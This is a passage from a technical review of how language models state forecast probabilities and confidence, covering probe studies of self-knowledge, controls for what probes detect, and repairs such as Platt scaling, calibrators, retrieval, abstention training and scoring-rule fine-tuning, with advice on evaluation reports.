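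The important position was the line break just after the answer, before anything in the text shows that a rating will be requested. When the researchers copied the model's internal activity at this position from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The opposite swap raised it. With a short prompt, blocking attention to the line break while the model wrote its rating changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking attention to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. The model therefore seems to assess its answer automatically, store the result and retrieve it when asked for a rating.

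The model's assessment of its answer includes more than the answer's token probabilities. Those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activity at the line break explained 38%. The researchers could also predict correctness from activity at other points, but altering that activity had no effect on the rating. A probe can therefore find information that the model does not use when it writes its number.

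In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that models don't use much of their information about their own accuracy when they state their confidence. They studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One probe predicted how often a model got a question right over 50 attempts, and another predicted the confidence it stated. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity. The cosine of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the Qwen model, the cosine was below 0.04 at every layer, so the model represents its accuracy and its stated confidence almost separately.

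This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. Two probes at right angles can also give correlated predictions, since the activity they measure may rise and fall together. Comparing the two probes' predictions on the same questions would be a more direct test. The relationship also depends heavily on the prompt. When Miao and Ungar instead found the directions by comparing average activity in high and low cases, the similarity reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in one reply.

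The two studies are compatible if stated confidence reflects only some of a model's information about its accuracy. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, so it was informative but incomplete. Neither study examined stated probabilities of future events, which a model might produce differently.

### Whose knowledge does a probe find?

A successful probe may have learned which questions are hard for everyone, or which topics usually have a certain answer. This problem has existed since Kadavath and colleagues introduced the idea of predicting, before a model answers, the chance that it knows the answer. They called this chance P(IK), for "I know".

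P(IK), the probability a model gives that it knows the answer, rose when relevant information was supplied. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the largest model gave 18%, but it gave 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the hall. A version trained only on trivia had an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia but only 0.606 on story completion, so it may partly have learned what hard trivia questions look like.

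To separate self-knowledge from question difficulty, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size trained on different data. On questions that only model A answered correctly, the average P(IK) was 46% for A and 41% for B. On questions that only B answered correctly, it was 41% for A and 48% for B. P(IK) therefore reflected more than general difficulty, but the model that knew the answer averaged only about six points higher.

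Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) made this comparison a stricter control in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained probes to predict whether one model would answer correctly, using either that model's internal activity or another model's. Across all questions, probes using the model's own activity were not consistently more accurate. But the two models were both right or both wrong on 75–80% of questions, so a probe that had learned when one model succeeds could usually predict when the other would. On the questions where only one model was right, using the model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. Most of what such probes detect can therefore be detected without the model's own activity, although for facts some of it cannot.

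Forecasting adds another problem, because a probe trained on outcomes can learn to forecast on its own. If the model's internal activity represents only a question's topic, the probe can still learn from the outcomes that trade deals usually miss their deadlines, which the model may never have known. The probe can also learn features of the prompt. Eternis-Forecaster was right 86–94% of the time when the articles in the prompt contained the answer and 26–33% of the time otherwise, so a probe could do well just by detecting whether the answer was there.

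Each alternative explanation needs its own control.

| What the probe may have learned | Control |
|---|---|
| Which questions are hard | Compare it with a probe on another model's activity, on questions only one model gets right |
| Which topics usually resolve "yes" | Test on topics left out of the training, and compare with each topic's base rate |
| The wording of the question or answer | Compare with a classifier that sees only the text |
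| What a plausible answer looks like | Remove the evidence from the prompt and test again |
| Patterns that arise by chance | Shuffle the outcomes, and include a task the model can't do |
| Information the model doesn't use | Alter the activity and check whether the number changes |

Villuri and colleagues show why these checks matter. When they removed the premises from their logical arguments, the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.96 to 0.82. Much of the signal therefore came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. When the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one but swapped their roles, the AUROC fell from 0.92 with premises to 0.59 without them. This larger drop is much better evidence that the model had checked the argument. In another test, models wrote their own conclusions, and ten simple features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness at least as well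 as a probe did.

They also included a task on which a sound method should find little signal. The model had to judge where an ant would be after a series of moves on a grid, and the wrong positions looked like the right ones. For paths of four to six moves, the model's preference for "yes" had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58. For two or three moves, which the model could partly follow, the AUROCs were 0.59 and 0.70. The probe found no strong signal on the longer paths, where the model had failed to work out the answer.

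### Deciding between missing and unexpressed knowledge

If no method finds a signal, the evidence suggests that the model lacks the knowledge. If a signal appears in the model's reasoning, output probabilities or internal activity but not in its stated number, the model is failing to express what it knows. An evaluator should apply this rule separately to each group of questions, and also ask the model directly about the facts.

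| Finding | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Stated numbers separate likely events from unlikely ones but are too high or too low | Miscalibration |
| The reasoning supports a different number, and outcomes show that number to be better on average | Information lost between the reasoning and the number |
| Repeated answers or candidate numbers separate events better than the single number does | Information that affects the output but not the written number |
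| Only a probe separates them, and it passes the controls | Information that stays inside the model |
| No method separates them, although the same methods work where the model has the facts | Missing knowledge |

The condition in the last row is essential because a method that finds nothing anywhere may not work. The number of questions also matters. With 60 questions and 12 events that happened, chance alone can produce an AUROC from about 0.32 to 0.68, so a result of 0.5 doesn't rule out a useful signal. With 300 questions and 60 events that happened, the range narrows to about 0.42 to 0.58.

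A single case, such as a model stating 5% despite the minister's announced departure, can reveal a fault in expression but can't establish that knowledge is missing. If the model's reasoning doesn't mention the departure, the evaluator still has to ask the model about it directly. When a developer provides neither token probabilities nor internal activity, outsiders have only the model's reasoning, repeated answers and responses to factual questions, so a conclusion that knowledge is missing is less certain.

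## Choosing the repair

The right repair depends on the failure. Recalibration corrects miscalibration, but a model that lacks knowledge needs more information or has to indicate that it has none. If the model has information that its stated probabilities don't reflect, the evaluator needs a better way to elicit it. The wrong repair can improve the overall score while making the best forecasts worse.

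### Recalibration step by step

The usual method of recalibration is Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999. It works with log odds. An event with probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), and the logarithm of the odds is

logit(*p*) = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)].

This is zero at 50%, about −2.94 at 5% and about +2.94 at 95%. Platt scaling multiplies the log odds by one number, adds another, and converts the result back into a probability:

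corrected *p* = σ(*a* × logit(*p*) + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

The evaluator finds *a* and *b* by converting past forecasts with known outcomes to log odds, then searching for the two values that give the lowest log loss. Log loss is the average of −ln(the corrected probability of the actual outcome). Raising *b* raises every forecast. An *a* above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, and an *a* between 0 and 1 pulls them towards it.

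In the earlier invented example, an informed model gave secure ministers a 5% chance of leaving and insecure ones a 20% chance, but 10% of the secure ministers and 40% of the insecure ones left. Fitting the rule to those 200 cases gives *a* ≈ 1.15 and *b* ≈ 1.19, which turns 5% into 10% and 20% into 40%. It would also turn 50% into 77%, but the model had made no forecasts near 50%, so no data support that correction.

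The evaluator has to test the rule on questions that weren't used to fit it. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) fits the rule on half of the cases and applies it to the other half, then swaps the halves. Recalibration lowered the Brier scores of four untrained models by 0.077 to 0.102, but those of three trained models by only 0.001 to 0.007. Miscalibration therefore accounted for much more of the untrained models' error than of the trained models'.

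### Why recalibration cannot add resolution

A recalibration rule uses only the stated number. If a model gives 5% to two questions, both get the same correction, even if one event is far more likely than the other. The rule can change the number attached to each group of forecasts but can't split a group, so resolution can't rise. As long as *a* is positive, the order of the forecasts and the AUROC stay the same.

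In Dai and colleagues' results, for example, Platt scaling reduced Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error from 0.104 to 0.034 and its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129, while its AUROC stayed at 0.723. Recalibration alone took the model from scoring worse than a constant forecast of the base rate to scoring better, as it had for Qwen2.5-72B.

### The wrong repair

In an invented example, a model assigns a 5% probability to each of 80 events. It has information on 20 of them, and one of those happens. It gives 5% as a default for the other 60, and 12 of those happen. In total, 13 of the 80 events happen, so a recalibration rule changes every 5% to 16.25%.

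| Brier score | Informed (20) | Defaults (60) | All 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 5% for all | 0.0475 | 0.1825 | 0.149 |
| One rule: 16.25% for all | 0.060 | 0.161 | 0.136 |
| Separate rules: 5% and 20% | 0.0475 | 0.160 | 0.132 |
| Separate rules, then retrieval | 0.0475 | 0.115 | 0.098 |

The single rule improves the overall score, but it worsens the informed forecasts, which were already right, and leaves the defaults below their 20% rate.

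Someone who investigates any event given at least a 10% chance would check none of the 80 before recalibration and all of them afterwards. With separate rules, that person would check the 60 defaults. In the last row, a hypothetical search for information splits those 60 into 20 events with a 50% chance, of which 10 happen, and 40 with a 5% chance, of which two happen. The person would then check only 20 events and find 10 of the 13 that happen.

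Separate rules require a way to tell the groups apart, such as factual questions about each case or the model's statement of what it based its number on. The sorting doesn't have to be perfect. If 10 of the defaults, including two for events that happen, are mistakenly put in the informed group, separate rules still score about 0.134.

Small groups are a bigger problem. One event in 20 cases is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%, so a rule fitted only on the informed group would be close to a guess.

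### Recalibrating by type of question

*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) makes the same criticism of ordinary Platt scaling, which assumes that errors are uniform across a task, and fits separate rules for clusters of similar cases. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, uses a compromise that copes better with small groups. All questions share the same *a* and *b*, and each source of questions *s* has its own adjustment, δ*s*:

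corrected *p* = σ(*a* × logit(*p*) + *b* + δ*s*).

Fitting adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared adjustments. A source therefore departs far from the shared rule only if it has many questions and their outcomes support the departure.

Murphy tested this on 400 questions from ForecastBench, which draws on nine sources, including prediction markets, stock prices and Wikipedia tables. The scores are on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. One test used a model without search but with the base rate for each type of question. Ordinary Platt scaling lowered its score by 0.1 points, while adjusting by source raised it by 2.7. A 2.7-point gain from a starting score of 60 would lower the Brier score from 0.160 to about 0.139.

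The ordinary rule failed for the same reason as in the 80-question example. Some types of question had base rates close to zero, and the model was right to give them very low forecasts, but the shared correction pulled those forecasts towards the middle.

Murphy's main system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, searches for information before it answers. Recalibrating its forecasts by source gave no statistically clear improvement overall. Such recalibration can correct miscalibration that differs between sources, but within a single source it can't distinguish a 5% based on information from a 5% given by default.

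### A calibrator that reads the question

The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator is a small language model, with about 1 billion parameters, that reads both the question and another model's stated probability. Dai and colleagues trained it on 7,824 resolved questions from Metaculus and Polymarket and tested it on 1,614 later ones.

The calibrator gives a distribution over the possible values of the event's probability, rather than one corrected number. It builds this distribution by combining five Beta distributions. A Beta distribution has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) both have a mean of 60%, but the second is more tightly concentrated around it. The calibrator outputs the combined distribution's mean as its corrected forecast, along with the variance, which is meant to show how uncertain that forecast is.

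The model can't learn the variance from outcomes alone, because the chance of a "yes" is 60% under both distributions. The training therefore also used the spread of human forecasts on Metaculus. For Polymarket, which has no such record, it used the movement of the price over time.

| Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.146 | 0.723 | 0.104 |
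| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.723 | 0.034 |
| Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.125 | 0.742 | 0.027 |

The calibrator could raise the AUROC because it can adjust two forecasts of 5% differently if the questions differ. It also has some knowledge of its own, since it had an AUROC of 0.650 when given only the question, without another model's forecast. It mainly repairs miscalibration. It can also replace a poor default with a better rate for that kind of event, but it can't supply facts about a minister unknown to both models.

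### Supplying the missing information

Retrieval, which means finding relevant material and adding it to the prompt, is the only repair here that can turn a default forecast into an informed one. Murphy's agent can take up to ten steps to search the web, read pages or look up data. The final forecast combines the probabilities from five separate runs.

The fairest comparison is with a baseline that uses no language model. Its forecast is the market price where there is one and the base rate for that type of question otherwise. The agent, which also saw the market prices, scored 3.4 points higher on the Brier Index overall. Most of the clear gain was on questions about data series, where the agent scored 62.7 and the base rates scored 58.3 (Brier scores of about 0.139 and 0.174). On market questions the agent scored 2.3 points higher, which could be chance.

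Retrieved material can also mislead. One question asked whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the agent's first search suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail, and it lowered its forecast to 5%. It then found Donald Trump's executive order and the news that Google Maps had changed its label, and raised its forecast to 65%. At the end, it took into account that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images that someone has to edit by hand, and it submitted 28%. The other four runs missed this, and the average forecast was 57%. The name didn't appear in time, so a forecast of 5% would have had a squared error of 0.0025, compared with about 0.32 for the average forecast.

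One case can't show how often this happens. But the material was true and on topic, so a relevance filter would not have removed it, which makes this problem harder to prevent than the earlier confusion between two things called MATS. An evaluator should compare forecasts with and without retrieval for each type of question, and keep retrieval only where it helps.

When the test uses past questions, the search must not return the answer. Murphy restricted searches by date and had a second model remove suspicious results. A later check still found information from after the forecast date in about 1.5% of the remaining results.

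### Declining to answer

If nobody can supply the missing information, the model can decline to answer. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained two small open models to do this on factual questions. The training taught them when to answer from the information they had. It could not improve the search, because every method tested received the same five retrieved Wikipedia passages for each question.

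During training, the model answers each question several times. If *c* is its confidence, which the researchers calculate from its token probabilities, the rewards are

right answer: 1 − 0.5(1 − *c*)²

wrong answer: −1 − 0.5*c*²

"I don't know": 0.5(2*q* − 1).

Here *q* is the probability, estimated from the model's other attempts, that it would answer that question correctly less than half the time. If it answered four times and was right once, *q* is about 0.81 and the reward for declining is about 0.31. If it was right three times out of four, *q* is about 0.19 and the reward for declining is about −0.31. The aim is to discourage the model from declining questions it can answer.

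The drawback is still large. The published scores for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, imply the shares below. The comparison model was trained with rewards only for right answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to be right | 49.5% | 50.5% | 0.1% |
| CalibraRL | 26.5% | 12.1% | 61.4% |

CalibraRL avoided 38 wrong answers per 100 questions but lost 23 right ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The tradeoff was worse on TriviaQA, where the model could answer more of the questions. Right answers minus wrong ones came to 45.9 per 100 questions, compared with 47.1 for the model that always answered. The training also didn't always carry over to new material. A version trained on TriviaQA gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones on HotpotQA, whose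 questions require combining several facts.

CalibraRL can reduce the harm from missing knowledge, but it can't supply that knowledge. Its calibration results are for confidence in answers rather than event probabilities. Its reward for declining doesn't suit event probabilities, because it doesn't distinguish chance from missing information. Training a model to estimate event probabilities has to separate the two, as the artificial problems did for Aggarwal's small model.

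### Keeping the forecast and adding a warning

For a forecast, a warning such as "based only on how often ministers leave" is often better than saying nothing. The warning also lets the evaluator tell default forecasts from informed ones and recalibrate each group separately.

The variance from the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator looks like a ready-made warning. Dai and colleagues found that forecasts with a higher variance had larger errors, and that the variance was a more reliable guide than the models' stated confidence. But part of that relationship is built into the mathematics. For a single Beta distribution with mean *m*, the variance is

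*m*(1 − *m*)/(α + β + 1),

and the expected squared error of a calibrated forecast of *m* is *m*(1 − *m*). Both are largest at 50%. With the same α + β, a forecast of 50% has about five times the variance and five times the expected error of a forecast of 5%, even if both rest on the same amount of information. To show that the variance measures missing information, an evaluator would need to compare forecasts with the same mean and different variances.

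The variance also doesn't measure what the original model is missing, because the calibrator learned it from agreement among people and has no access to the original model's knowledge. If everyone agrees that a new minister is safe, the variance may be low even though the original model has no information about him.

As an alternative, Murphy's agent keeps a written record of its current probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and the open questions. An evaluator can check a sample of the record's claims.

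### Getting more out of the model

When a model has information that its stated probability doesn't reflect, the easiest repair is to ask several times and average the answers. In Dai and colleagues' test, averaging ten answers per question raised Qwen3-32B's AUROC from 0.661 to 0.700 and improved its Brier score from 0.158 to 0.143. Platt scaling improved the Brier score by about as much, to 0.142, but left the AUROC at 0.661. Comparing Brier scores alone can therefore miss that the two repairs fix different problems.

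Keeping a structured record can also help. Murphy compared the agent with a version that had the same tools but kept no record. The record added 3.0 points on the Brier Index for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, but GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with it. Part of the gain may have come from better searches, since the record lists open questions, so the comparison does not test unexpressed knowledge alone.

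*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses the reasoning behind each probability to revise it. For every question, the system writes related questions, such as whether the opposite outcome or a stricter version of the event will occur. GPT-5.1 searches for news and forecasts each one separately. A smaller model, trained on past outcomes, then reads all the forecasts with their reasoning and produces new probabilities.

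This lowered the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.1517 to 0.1375. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%, so the reasoning contained information that was missing from the numbers. Some of the gain probably came from searching more, because each related question triggered its own search. Averaging ten runs of the original question, which also adds searches, lowered the score by 6.6%.

### Training with scoring rules

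A developer can also train the model to state better probabilities. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events. The prompt included summaries of news from before the forecast date. The model answered each question eight times, and training made it more likely to give the answers that scored above the average of those eight. The researchers repeated this with five proper scoring rules, which all reward honest probabilities.

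| | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.186 | 0.725 | 0.110 |
| Trained on the Brier score | 0.165 | 0.751 | 0.057 |
| Trained on the log score | 0.165 | 0.741 | 0.043 |

The events happened in 28.5% of the 965 test questions, so always forecasting that base rate would have given a Brier score of 0.204. Compared with that baseline, the original model scored 9% better and the model trained on the Brier score scored 19% better.

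Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide the gains into three parts: less bias (probabilities that are too high or too low on average), less noise (variation unrelated to the outcomes) and more information (variation that follows the outcomes). They expressed each part as a percentage of the untrained model's estimated Brier score.

| | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
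| Trained on the Brier score | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Trained on the log score | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

Most of the improvement was in bias, some of which recalibration could have fixed with far less computation. The study doesn't compare the trained models with a recalibrated version of the original, so the extra value of training is uncertain. Recalibration can't provide the smaller gain in information. The news was already in the prompt, so this gain reflects better use of the available facts. The difference between the two rules is also less certain than it appears in the first table. Over three training runs each, both rules had an average AUROC of 0.7395, although the estimated difference in information remained.

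Scoring rules can repair miscalibration and some failures to use information. They reward a model with no information for stating the base rate, but not for warning that this probability is a default.

The same approach works for stated confidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, look at the probability *q*ᵢ that a model gives to writing each number *i* from 0 to 100, and train it to reduce

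Σ *q*ᵢ(*y* − *i*/100)²,

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that puts most of its probability on 95 therefore pays a large penalty when it is wrong. Across five sets of questions, the average calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.277 to 0.108. For Qwen2.5 7B it fell only from 0.378 to 0.287, with almost no change on school mathematics. In theory, this training ends with all the probability on one number for each question. If so, an evaluator could no longer find extra information in the other numbers the model might have written.

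### When a repair goes stale

A recalibration rule is fitted to one system's errors on one mix of questions. When Yuan and colleagues applied a Platt rule from an earlier forecasting system, their forecaster's Brier score got worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

A new mix of questions can do the same damage. Dai and colleagues applied their rules to 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a market they had not used for training. Platt scaling raised Qwen3-32B's calibration error there from 0.097 to 0.148 and its Brier score from 0.238 to 0.251, probably because a larger share of the events happened. In Nel's separate sample from Kalshi, about 40% did, compared with 17% in Dai and colleagues' main test set. The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator instead reduced the calibration error to 0.059, perhaps because it uses the text of the questions.

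If only the base rate has changed, the evaluator can correct for it by adding the difference in log odds between the new rate and the old one:

new logit = old logit + logit(new rate) − logit(old rate).

For example, if the base rate rises from 20% to 35%, a forecast of 10% becomes about 19%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a correction of this kind, and cites work in which using about 50 new cases with known outcomes recovered most of the lost calibration. But if the events are rare, only two or three of those 50 might have happened, so forecasters will need more cases. The formula also doesn't help if the model has changed, because its old errors may have disappeared.

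### What an evaluation report should state

A single score doesn't tell a reader which failure the evaluator found. The report should give:

- the model version, the date, the exact prompt, whether the model could search, and how many answers the evaluator averaged;
- what the software did with missing or unreadable replies;
- the groups of questions, how many events happened in each, and how the evaluator established whether the model had the facts;
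- the most common number in each group and how often the model gave it;
- for each group, the Brier score next to that of a constant forecast at the base rate, followed by calibration error, resolution and AUROC, with intervals;
- how the forecasts changed when the prompt supplied a missing fact, and when it supplied a placebo;
- where the evaluator looked for unexpressed knowledge, and which methods were unavailable;
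- the data used to fit and test any repair, its effect on each group, and what would require fitting it again.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) also puts the Brier score ahead of calibration error, so that a constant forecast can't look strong. How missing replies are handled can matter just as much. In Murphy's early tests, Kimi K2.5 submitted a forecast for 82.4% of market questions with its structured record but only 6.2% without it, and the software counted each failed run as a 50% forecast. Murphy left those results out because the apparent improvement came partly from submitting forecasts more often.

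The conclusion should name the failure for each group and say what remains uncertain. With invented numbers, it might read as follows:

The model was miscalibrated on 200 questions where it knew the main facts. It ranked events well, but they happened about twice as often as it stated, and recalibration corrected this on new questions. On 200 questions where it lacked the facts, it had a knowledge-boundary failure. It answered 5% in 88% of cases and gave no warning. Its forecasts changed sensibly when the prompt supplied the facts, but hardly at all when the prompt contained a placebo. Repeated answers and written reasoning showed no sign of unexpressed knowledge, but the model's internal activity was not available.
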